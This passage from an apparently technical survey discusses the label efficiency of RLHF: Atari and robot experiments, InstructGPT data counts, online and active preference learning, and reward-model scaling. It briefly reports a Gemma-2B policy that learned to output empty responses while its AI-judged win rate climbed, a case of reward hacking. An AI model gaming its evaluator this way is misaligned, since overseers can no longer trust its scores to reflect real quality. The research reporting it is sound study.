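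Christiano and colleagues also tried training the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. A total contains more information, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The researchers suggest that the network had trouble fitting the totals because their scale varied so widely. On the Atari games, where they limited each reward to between −1 and 1, neither kind of label was consistently better.

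### Why so few steps needed a label

Each Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and each clip covered 25. People compared two clips at a time, so in 5,500 comparisons they saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55 per cent of the run. At 15 steps per second, the program played for about 930 hours, while people spent around five hours judging. For the robots, 700 comparisons covered at most 84,000 steps.

The share is small partly because many policy updates reuse the same reward model, as in the 1/T argument for PG-RLHF, and partly because the rewards were simple. The true robot rewards were quadratic functions of the measured quantities. A reward based on 20 quantities, for example, would have only 231 coefficients.

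The absolute number of labels is stronger evidence than a low share, which may only mean that an algorithm needs many trajectories. In the robot tests described in the section on policy gradients, a reward model trained on about a thousand comparisons failed badly, although two of the robots were of the same types. Those comparisons covered whole trajectories, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips, which show much more precisely where the reward comes from. They found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and chose the shortest length at which people didn't spend most of their time working out what was happening.

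"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that an Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and that its 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Reducing the number of labels further would therefore have saved little money. Labels would make up more of the total cost if the judges were experts or computing were cheaper.

### How a learned reward can beat the true one

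In Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars, and a program that steers at random rarely does so. People tended to prefer clips in which the car made progress towards overtaking. A reward model fitted to their answers rewards that progress, so the policy gets useful feedback long before it first overtakes. On the Ant task, people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and standing upright turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

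Synthetic labels contain no such advice, but robots trained with 1,400 of them still performed slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model also assigns positive reward to behaviour that usually comes just before high reward. A learned reward can therefore reduce the number of trajectories needed, even if it is less accurate than the true reward. The bounds do not include this effect, because any difference from the true reward counts as an error in them.

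*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), policy gradient training on a learned reward model did better than training on the true reward.

The variance of the rewards explains this. If a policy writes two responses equally often, the gradient that shifts probability to the better one is proportional to the difference in their rewards, so a difference of 0.1 gives a gradient a tenth as large as a difference of 1. In one test, the researchers changed the true reward so that it still ranked all responses correctly but separated them less. Training on it then worked less well than training on less accurate reward models. A learned reward can therefore achieve more than the true reward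 in a fixed number of updates.

### Prompts, responses and comparisons in InstructGPT

No true reward exists for a chat assistant, so InstructGPT has no such control, but its data counts are public. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the prompt count gives a range for the other two units:

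| | Reward model | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 33,207 | 31,144 |
| Responses | 133,000 to 299,000 | About 256,000 |
| Pairs with a human judgement | At most 199,000 to 1.2 million | None |

(The number of pairs is an upper limit because the team dropped ties.)

A new prompt shows the learner a new situation and has to come from a user or a contractor. Generating a new response to an old prompt takes only computing time, and a new pair may take no extra work because it follows from an existing ranking. Pairs from the same ranking also overlap in information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all pairs from a prompt together in one training step prevented this overfitting.

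The n in the theory is the number of independent comparisons, and none of these units matches it. The earlier calculation for rankings split into pairs assumes that the responses are of nearly equal quality. Under that assumption, the 33,207 rankings are equivalent to between 120,000 and 359,000 independent comparisons.

Labels are also a much larger share of interactions than for Atari. InstructGPT's policy training used 256,000 responses, or about eight for every ranking. The rankings gave between 0.8 and 4.7 pairs per response if ties are ignored. Counting tokens instead of responses would make the share far smaller. The share of labels in RLHF is therefore not always below one per cent, and it depends on what counts as an interaction.

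### Labels gathered during training

The theory predicts that comparisons from a weak policy may provide little information about a better one. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all labels at the beginning of training. On Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips.

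The tenfold saving in labels mentioned in the discussion of REGIME comes from Asghari and colleagues, who compared four methods on a nine-billion-parameter language model. They simulated the human choices with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

1. The offline method collects all labels on the initial model's responses.
2. The periodic method retrains on all labels so far after every 25,600 labels, and collects the next ones on the new policy's responses.
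3. The online method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, and asks about two random responses out of 16.
4. The information-directed method also works online, but picks the pair out of the 16 responses whose outcome is most uncertain. It measures this by how much 100 small networks disagree about the probability that one response wins.

All three alternatives did much better than the offline method, and one of them, the fourth method, achieved the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels could match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold saving. They had only 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the billion-label figure is 5,000 times beyond their data.

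The online gain may not come only from better labels. Researchers can check this in mathematics, where a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one. Training a model on the result of that comparison is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes as RLHF with a checking function in place of the reward model. It is the closest modern counterpart to learning under a known reward, although someone still has to supply the correct answers.

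*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) trained models on mathematics with such a check and on general instructions with an existing reward model. In both cases, offline DPO did clearly worse than online training and than a version that updated the response generator only occasionally. Since no reward had to be learned for mathematics, the advantage there must come from optimising the policy on its own current responses. Some of the label saving that Asghari and colleagues found may have the same cause.

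*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward more directly. It bases rewards on a language model's estimate of the probability that a response is right, instead of on correct answers, and reports accuracy and sample efficiency comparable to training with the correct answers. An imperfect reward therefore does not necessarily increase the number of responses a learner must generate. The experiment is weak evidence about how many human labels are needed, because the evaluator had already learned to judge answers during its own training.

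### Choosing which pairs to label

Choosing informative pairs is central to REGIME and many later algorithms, but the experimental evidence for it is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks, asking about the clips on which their three networks disagreed worked worse than asking about random clips. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the information-directed method did best. It differed from the online method mainly in how it chose pairs and in its larger reward head, the part of the network that outputs the reward. A larger head did not help the other methods, so most of the improvement over the online method probably came from how it chose pairs.

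Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, report a negative result for online DPO. They tested models with up to seven billion parameters, giving random choice and an active method, APL, the same number of labels. AI judges supplied the labels and also measured how often the trained model beat its starting version:

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, APL |
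|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| General instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

APL's apparent success in the third row is uncertain because both win rates varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. APL also took 20 times as long per cycle of labelling and training.

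The way APL chooses pairs may explain part of this. It first selects prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then selects the pairs whose estimated rewards differ most. In the theory, such pairs are often the least informative because they fall on the flat part of the preference curve. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead chooses pairs whose estimated rewards are nearly equal. It reports consistent improvements over existing methods in both the accuracy of the reward model and the quality of the responses it selects. The result of Oh and colleagues is therefore evidence against one method of choosing pairs, and they acknowledge that they tested only one.

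Their experiments also show why win rate alone is a poor measure of label efficiency. In one run, Gemma-2B gradually learned to produce empty responses while its judged win rate rose above 70 per cent. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, random choice led to such collapses more often than APL did, but the difference was much smaller for other models.

### What additional labels buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons. Each smaller model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The gain in true reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

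The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of 1,000 such draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a learner can do no better than pick the best of those. If every judged response is a possible answer to the new prompt, the upper bound on the gain is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, an increase of 37 per cent for 500 times as many labels.

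The theory also limits how far the policy should move from the reference model. The largest useful KL divergence between them grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by about 2.3.

The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the gain, log M 99.0 per cent and √M only 80 per cent. With noisy labels, log M fitted that model's gain slightly better than √(log M) did. The test prompts were new, so the small models had never seen a comparison of any of the responses they chose from. Their gains came from generalising between responses. The theory represents this only by assuming that some judged responses also suit other prompts.

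These results do not contradict the 1/ε² rate in most of the bounds, because those bounds count the labels needed to come within ε of the best policy, while Aouad and colleagues measured improvement over the reference model. They also added labels by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment does not show the effect of collecting more labels on the same prompts. They did not train any policies, so they did not measure how much of the gain would remain after full training.

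The theory also predicts that learning a reward with more unknown parameters takes more labels. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards, so the number of base rewards is the reward dimension d. A larger number describes a user's taste in greater detail but requires more labels to find that user's weights. The experiments examine this trade-off with 40 labels per user, which is possible only because labels from many other users have already determined the base rewards.

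### How informative real comparisons are

None of these experiments measures the constants in the worst-case bounds. To test the factor 1/α, an experiment would have to vary the reward range and count how many labels each range requires. SE-POPO's experiments, for example, used only one reward scale. However, researchers can estimate the average slope of the preference curve from how often people disagree.

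Suppose everyone prefers the first item of a pair with the same probability p. Two people then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is p(1 − p). Averaged over pairs, the slope is therefore half the rate of disagreement. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, which gives an average slope of about 0.137. The largest possible slope is 0.25, and the smallest for a reward range of 10 is about 0.00005.

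An experiment by Aouad and colleagues gave a similar result. In their simulation of noisy choices, 33.6 per cent of the labels favoured the response with the lower reward, which implies an average slope of at least 0.168. Both figures suggest that typical comparisons between responses from similar models are fairly informative, so bounds based on the smallest slope greatly overstate the number of labels such pairs require. The InstructGPT figure may be too high, because differences in taste also cause disagreement. An average also doesn't describe the rare pairs with a large difference in reward.

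When two items differ greatly in reward, real people's comparisons may be even less informative than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model assuming a ten per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes however large the difference is. The worse item then wins at least five per cent of the time, which makes it harder to detect the rare upsets that show how large the difference is. Under this assumption, estimating a difference of 5 to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 148,000 comparisons, compared with the 15,000 calculated earlier without random answers.
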